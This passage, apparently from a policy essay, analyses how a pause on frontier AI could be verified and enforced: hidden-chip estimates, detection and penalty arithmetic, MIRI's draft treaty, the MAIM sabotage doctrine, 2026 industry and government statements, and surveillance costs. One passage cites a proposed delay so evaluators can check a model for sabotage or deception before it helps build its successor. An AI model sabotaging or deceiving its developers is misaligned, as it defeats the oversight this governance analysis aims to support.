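The two figures are therefore compatible, since 500,000 is the size of a project in a particular story and 1.5 million is a median estimate of what such a project might acquire if nobody caught it. Both are well inside the range for diversion, while Alexander's 1.5% is just above it.

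Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes a story in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station (80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). At about one kilowatt each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw around 500 MW, more than xAI's Colossus did in early 2025, though newer chips may need less. A site that size would be conspicuous above ground. The power station presumably makes the site easier to hide, because the project can take electricity before it reaches the grid and use the river for cooling.

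The upper end of the plan's range looks low compared with existing estimates of unexplained and smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's unexplained million is about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled to China is 1.4% of that stock. Those chips went to many buyers, so a covert project would have had to collect them. Still, for the plan to work, its investigators would have to track chips much better than anyone has so far. This is plausible because they would have inspectors and company records that outsiders lack today, but only if both governments cooperate.

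### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

Plan A doesn't depend on finding every chip. The argument is that a secret project with a tiny share of the world's compute would progress too slowly to overtake the open projects. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The parties to the agreement could use those years to learn how to make more capable AI safe.

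One reader of the scenario calculated that, without a pause, developers would reach superintelligence about a year after the pause's start date, while the covert project would reach it about 14 years after that date, in about 2044. The reader asked why the covert project would take so much longer. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that without the pause, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/200 of that research compute.

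If the speed of research rose in proportion to compute, a year's work would take 200 years. If it rose with the square root of compute, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the same work would take about 14 years. The square-root rule happens to match the story. The result is sensitive to the number of hidden chips, and with 2.8 million the project would need only six years.

But the 100 million H100-equivalents would belong to several companies, which in a race would keep many discoveries from one another. If the leading company had a quarter of the computing power, it would have 50 times as much as the covert project, and the square-root rule would give seven years instead of 14. Comparing the covert project with all the companies together would be fair under the agreement, because they would share their research, but the one-year estimate comes from the race.

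### Better algorithms, leaked research and a late start

The plan's open research would let a hidden project use what the permitted projects learned, so it wouldn't have to make every discovery itself. The last two columns of the table show how long these outside improvements would take to make up for the hidden project's smaller stock of chips, if it could use every improvement. One column uses the recent rate of threefold a year, and the other uses Rahman's slower rate for a world under a treaty.

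| Hidden H100-equivalents | Disadvantage against 100 million | Years to do one year's work by the square-root rule | Years to close the gap at 1.5× a year | Years to close the gap at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 times | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 200 times | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 2.8 million | 36 times | 6 | 9 | 3 |

After closing the gap, the project would still have the original year's work to do. But it would also make its own discoveries while it waited, and the combination would be faster than either waiting or discovery alone. At the recent rate of improvement, the project would need a decade or less in every row of the table.

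Algorithms leak more easily than chips, so the AI Futures Project wants regulators to steer companies towards improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms. It also expects companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if they have to publish them. According to a comment on the project's plan, a co-author has accepted that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress. Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage this. He imagines a small agency that takes months to notice a risky new technique, by which time companies in several countries have copied it, and he expects regulation to slow progress by half at most. At half the recent rate, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would close the gap in a little under ten years.

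A defender of the plan replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small project couldn't use most of what leaked. This argument is stronger for a group with a few servers than for the project in the story. That project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a third of all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which is enough to use most methods that today's leading companies have developed.

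Starting the agreement late would shorten the time further. If AI systems could already do most AI research by then, a covert project could start with copies of those systems and have less left to discover. If only three months' work remained instead of a year's, the 14 years in the table would shrink to three and a half. A country could also divert more chips, because the world's stock is growing quickly. Supporters of the plan accept that covert projects would be much more worrying after a late start, which is one reason they want governments to begin early.

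Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so little compute, then without an agreement the leading companies could do it in a few months. This is a good answer to people who conclude that governments might as well let the race continue, because the more dangerous a small project is, the more dangerous the unrestricted race must be. But his argument doesn't make the small project easier to find, or show that an agreement would last long enough to be useful.

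Chip failures might also slow a covert project down. One critic of the plan thinks most AI chips break after about five years, which would end a project that couldn't replace them. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 94% would still work after 14 years. Failures may become more common as chips age, so the truth is probably between these two estimates. The same critic would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and guesses that spies would then have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project.

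The AI Futures Project thinks somebody would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it is more confident that governments could rule one out by 2040. The second claim relies partly on lie detectors that don't yet exist. One of the plan's authors gives them about a two-thirds chance of working in a world that pauses when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

The rest of the world's progress also affects how dangerous a hidden project of a given size would be. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage while the permitted projects kept advancing. If those projects had stopped, the same 100,000 might eventually be enough to take the lead. A complete halt would therefore need better detection than a slowdown, unless it also got rid of most of the world's chips. But a slowdown would leave many more chips and robots for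 a successful cheat to seize.

Counting hidden chips also misses cheating at declared sites. The plan concedes that a country might disguise forbidden research as permitted work. A commenter points out that the plan aims for "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified" but gives no comparable figure for how much disguised research could go undetected. Even if investigators met that target, the unverified 0.1% of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, ten times what Parshall's two-year training run would need.

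### How much doubt governments will accept

A government can use probability to estimate how likely it is to miss a project, but not to decide how large a risk to accept. Negotiators faced the same problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides considered sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the American government wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

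Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three of the tremor sites at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and inspectors who visited seven would have a 53% chance. Seismologists could not say whether 53% was enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests could do, how badly a government wanted the treaty, and how much it feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

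Some of the technical doubts were real. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Daley describes how opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught. Negotiators could have the same argument about AI using only the estimates for Plan A. An opponent could cite 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents and a gap that closes in three years, while a supporter could cite 200,000 and a gap that lasts 15 years.

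More inspections might not settle the argument. Daley warns that records detailed enough to reveal a forbidden training run might also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for war. A government that fears this will restrict access, leaving its rivals more doubtful and giving opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more inspections. Better software for analysing the records can make this worse, because it reveals more secrets as well as more violations.

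Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to negotiating positions. The experts would measure how much each method misses and how much sensitive information it reveals, and publish the range of uncertainty without publishing instructions for evasion. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on nuclear tests, and a later treaty adopted many of its methods, but that took two decades. If AI algorithms became even 1.5 times as efficient each year, they would be more than 3,000 times as efficient after two decades, and a limit of 100,000 hidden chips that seemed safe at the start would be far too high by the end.

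## Stopping an unsafe project and limiting the power to do so

Once an unsafe project is found, someone still has to stop it. A regulator can fine a company, and a court can order it to halt a training run, but neither has power over a foreign government's secret laboratory. Measures such as sabotage or an airstrike might work against the laboratory, but they would do great harm if the evidence were wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 countries, 45 of the 125 that the monitor flagged had no covert project.

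### Responses from fines to force

The table lists six responses, starting with the mildest, with a rough judgement of how well each would work against a project that has already been found.

| Response | Who could use it | Openly careless company | Secret models in a known company | Covert state programme | Small group with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and court orders | Regulators and courts where the company does business | Works if the penalty is large enough | Works if the penalty is large enough | Fails | Works only on people the police can identify |
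| Loss of chips or cloud access | Chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them | Works | Works | Slows its growth | Fails |
| Supervised shutdown | The host government, or inspectors it admits | Works | Works | Works only if the government agrees | Stops one machine but not other copies |
| Sanctions | Foreign governments | Works if the company needs foreign customers or chips | Works if the company needs foreign customers or chips | Uncertain | Fails |
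| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies | Unnecessary if courts work | Unnecessary if courts work | Delays the project | Fails |
| Force | Police at home, armed forces abroad | Police can enforce a court order | Police can enforce a court order | May destroy the site, but risks war | Police can seize the machines |

A government could quickly stop some companies by cutting off their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so orders to a few cloud companies could halt most of their work. Google owns its data centres, so cutting off its suppliers would affect it only when it needed new chips. A group with 16 chips and a downloaded model would be unaffected, because it already has everything it needs.

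To supervise a shutdown, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were off and stayed off, preserve the records as evidence, and find every copy of the weights. Even a company willing to shut down its project might need help, since OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026.

The speed of a response matters as much as its severity. Daley points out that if a monitor discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants governments to agree beforehand on a series of consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Officials could then take the mild steps early, on weak evidence, because asking an innocent company for its records does it little harm and they can apologise for the mistake.

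### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain 100 by cheating, has a 20% chance of getting caught, and loses the gain if caught. Cheating then gains it 80 on average, so the penalty for getting caught has to exceed 400 to outweigh that, because 20% of 400 is 80. If the developer could keep the gain even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed 500.

False accusations weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be punished anyway has less reason to obey. If the authority also punishes 5% of honest developers, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 533 to deter it.

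| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed with no false accusations | Penalty needed if 5% of honest developers are punished |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | No penalty is large enough |
| 20% | 400 | 533 |
| 40% | 150 | 171 |
| 80% | 25 | 27 |

Real fines look small by this standard. With a 20% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million outweighs gains of only up to $250,000. The EU's maximum of $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion outweighs gains of up to $75 million. Such a company takes in $300 million every 11 days, so it might still profit from skipping safety tests if that got a successful product to market a month early. The EU's power to withdraw a model from sale is probably a better deterrent than its fines.

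Raising the fine helps only up to a point. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and a ruinous penalty gives its managers a stronger reason to hide violations, which lowers the chance of catching them. Improving detection is often cheaper, since doubling the chance from 20% to 40% cuts the necessary penalty by more than half. Rewards for obeying also help. If a country gains 50 from belonging to an agreement and would lose that by cheating, the other penalties need to exceed only 350.

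The sum is least useful for a government that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world. Such a government may value success so highly that no trade sanction would deter it. A leader who sees no danger in the technology will also ignore the damage an accident would do at home.

### How the draft treaty would punish cheating

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, details how to enforce an international ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that an Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. At first its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under the Council would track chips and monitor training.

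A country that suspected another of cheating would begin by asking for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving.

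No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. That is enough to follow up good tips, but inspectors would need two and a half years to visit the roughly 50 American industrial sites where Parshall thinks a large project could hide. Searching for small sites at random would take thousands of visits.

If the Council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft is stricter about declared data centres. If inspectors couldn't establish what the chips there were doing, the owner would have to turn them off, even if no one had proved a violation.

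As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. It would need credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The draft forbids using these actions to seize territory or overthrow a government, and other members promise not to retaliate.

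The rule of unanimous consent would make it easier for a government to block an inspection than an attack. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could veto the inspection. But the United States wouldn't need the Council's permission to attack the site, and it could afterwards veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Refusing inspectors would look suspicious, which might discourage vetoes, but a country might also refuse in order to protect a legitimate military secret. An earlier version of the text, on If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII* page, would at least have required the Council to report on each attack to a conference of all the members.

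The agreement would be deliberately hard to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving, and it could still be attacked later if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft acknowledges the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. One suggested remedy is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. Each government would then have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

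The draft's other precedents also give little reason to expect that force would end an unsafe project. It cites Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, which suggests that the sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it. An AI project is harder to damage permanently than a uranium plant, because its most valuable product is a file that somebody can copy.

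### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

Governments could threaten each other's AI projects without a formal agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers are already approaching such a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would have a reason to do this even if they expected the builders to lose control of the AI, because that would endanger the rivals too.

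The rivals would start by spying. They could then secretly interfere with training, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

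The theory is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust and accounts for the possibility that a government may refuse to accept a rival's lead. But sabotage alone has to be very reliable to deter anyone. Suppose a government spends 10 on a project that would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If rivals stop it 80% of the time, the government's expected return is still 20. Rivals would have to stop it more than 90% of the time to bring the expected return below the 10 spent.

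Nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop "destabilizing" projects, particularly those in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Companies are moving towards this gradually, and outsiders struggle to measure how far they have got. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and still thought progress could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times its earlier rate. A foreign intelligence agency would know much less, and might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

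Secrecy and deterrence also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces, because training failures are common enough to disguise them. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and continue. It may also blame a rival for a real bug and retaliate if it has been warned to expect sabotage. Between nuclear powers, that mistake could do more harm than the unsafe project the threat was meant to prevent.

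Finally, saboteurs have to find the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* asserts that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is far more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for hidden sites. The paper argues more convincingly that hiding the world's largest supercomputer underground would be impractical, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. A covert project could be much smaller, and the threat of attack would give a government another reason to hide it.

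Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to restrain terrorists or small groups, for whom they recommend controls on chips and model weights. They also expect the standoff to be temporary and suggest that governments might eventually install joint off-switches like those in MIRI's draft. The two proposals overlap in other ways, since MIRI's treaty also relies on a threat of force and MAIM also needs inspections, to keep its threat from starting a war.

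### What companies and governments have agreed so far

Neither scheme is close to adoption, but the politics changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government for a way to slow AI. Its 1,134 signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

Their employers soon went further. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had all endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves.

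Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside companies, and government power to block training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This delay would cover internal use, which most existing laws neglect, and give evaluators time to look for sabotage or deception before the model wrote its successor's code. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

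Anthropic had already proposed some of these mechanisms in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's framework includes civil penalties for false statements and a system for assigning evaluators, so that developers can't choose the most lenient one. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

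David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He had already complained about costs, and he added that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Arithmetic supports his complaint about costs. If an audit cost $2 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. But some small models are dangerous, particularly modified versions of downloadable ones, so exempting all small models would meet his objection but leave that risk unaddressed. A better answer is to make small developers' duties cheap to meet, as California has done with its simpler reports.

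Congress may not settle the argument soon. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, finds support for strict regulation among the members elected in November, but expects any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sees the veto as a chance to pass lighter rules.

International statements have been stronger in tone than in content. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain's Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027, and that the AI Security Institute has warned there is no reliable proof that current safety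 methods will work on more powerful systems. Burnham may have trouble persuading his closest ally, President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* (Hits Radio).

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight.

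China has also sounded more worried. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation, and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make talks with the United States look more plausible than they did a year ago, but neither includes an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, which the draft treaty would require from the start.

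### What strong monitoring could do to everyone else

The powers used to expose a secret project can also be used against people who have nothing to do with one. If 130 sites were hidden among 235,000 possible hosts, 5,400 of the random inspections Parshall proposes would find about three of them on average, so inspectors would search about 1,800 innocent businesses for each site they found. If no secret project existed, all 5,400 businesses searched would be innocent. Electricity records can also show when people are at home or a factory is busy, and Parshall leaves the resulting privacy questions to others.

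As algorithms improve, governments would have to monitor more computers to stop unsafe projects. MIRI estimates that an H100 is between three and ten times as powerful as most home computers, so 16 H100s equal 48 to 160 home computers. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a single home computer will be able to do in about four years what takes 16 H100s today. A government that wanted to keep monitoring projects at that level of ability would then have to monitor home computers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI accepts that this would be morally undesirable and might not work, and gives this as a reason to restrict research into better algorithms now.

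That remedy would itself restrict freedom. One of the draft's precedents is the American "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Members would also track where AI researchers worked, and a footnote suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could use such powers against a scientist it disliked.

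MIRI answers that the race is a greater threat to liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing would leave power where it is. But an inspectorate could concentrate power too, for instance if the officials who decided which research was allowed also controlled the best permitted models. The strength of the reply also depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon, whereas people would lose privacy as soon as inspections began.

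Monitoring can also leak secrets to rivals and criminals. Daley warns that the danger grows over time, because a future AI system may be able to extract more from old records.

Critics also complain that limits restrain only those careful enough to accept them. MIRI itself estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It thinks that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that an agreement could still work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back the rest. This argument is persuasive for countries that have to import their chips, but the coalition's controls would not cover models that anyone can already download, and they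 depend on both superpowers staying in the coalition.

### Is the world vulnerable enough to justify it?

These arguments involve a more general question about how much surveillance a dangerous technology could justify, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless both the policing of individuals and cooperation between governments improve greatly.

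Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would fail. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wanted to use such a weapon, police who stopped 99.9% of those roughly 8,000 people would still miss eight. He therefore imagines an extreme system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of danger. He does not recommend building it now, and warns that even a system built with good intentions could later serve a tyrant.

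The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the opposing case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that fear of other disasters could lead people to accept a world government, and that a totalitarian one might last for a very long time because no free country would be left to compete with it or set a better example. His rough guess was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Robin Hanson, another economist, argued in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018) that a single government can make a single fatal mistake, whereas many competing governments are unlikely to all make the same one.

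Both sides describe disasters that nobody could undo, and neither has good evidence of how likely they are. For AI the choice is less stark at present, because training a leading model still takes thousands of chips and governments can watch factories and data centres instead of people. Bostrom's hypothesis fits small groups with downloaded models better, but even the police he describes would reach them after the weights had spread. Anthropic proposes investing in protection against biological and computer attacks, which would help no matter who launched them. Better vaccines and faster software fixes would also not put anyone under surveillance, though MIRI doubts that defenders could keep up with everything a superintelligence might invent.

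### Limits on the inspectors

A warrant requirement is the most familiar way to prevent abuse. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence against the business if they show that they chose it under a neutral plan. The same rule would suit random searches for AI chips. It would spare few innocent businesses from a visit, but it would make it harder for officials to single out those that had criticised the government. A judge in one country has no power over inspectors or spies in another, so an international agreement would need its own court or panel.

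Limits on what inspectors may collect would reduce the harm of each search. An electricity company could analyse its own records and hand over only the few addresses with suspicious patterns, and the law could forbid officials to use them for anything except finding chips. Without such a law, records tend to be put to other uses, as when Sacramento's utility sent lists of heavy users to the police. Daley wants inspection equipment to separate proof of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected party to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state.

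Requiring officials to agree on a shutdown makes it harder for one government to misuse the system, but also makes it more likely that a justified shutdown will be blocked. If an official wrongly approves 10% of baseless requests to shut down a data centre and correctly approves 90% of justified ones, two independent officials who must agree will approve only 1% of the baseless requests and 81% of the justified ones. The share of dangerous projects allowed to continue nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The trade-off is worse under MIRI's draft because one of the two officials may work for the suspect.

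A time limit is a useful compromise. The head of the draft treaty's technical body could tighten the training limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A law could give inspectors a similar power to halt a suspicious training run for a few days while a court looked at the evidence. If the inspectors were wrong, the developer would lose a few days' work and could claim compensation.
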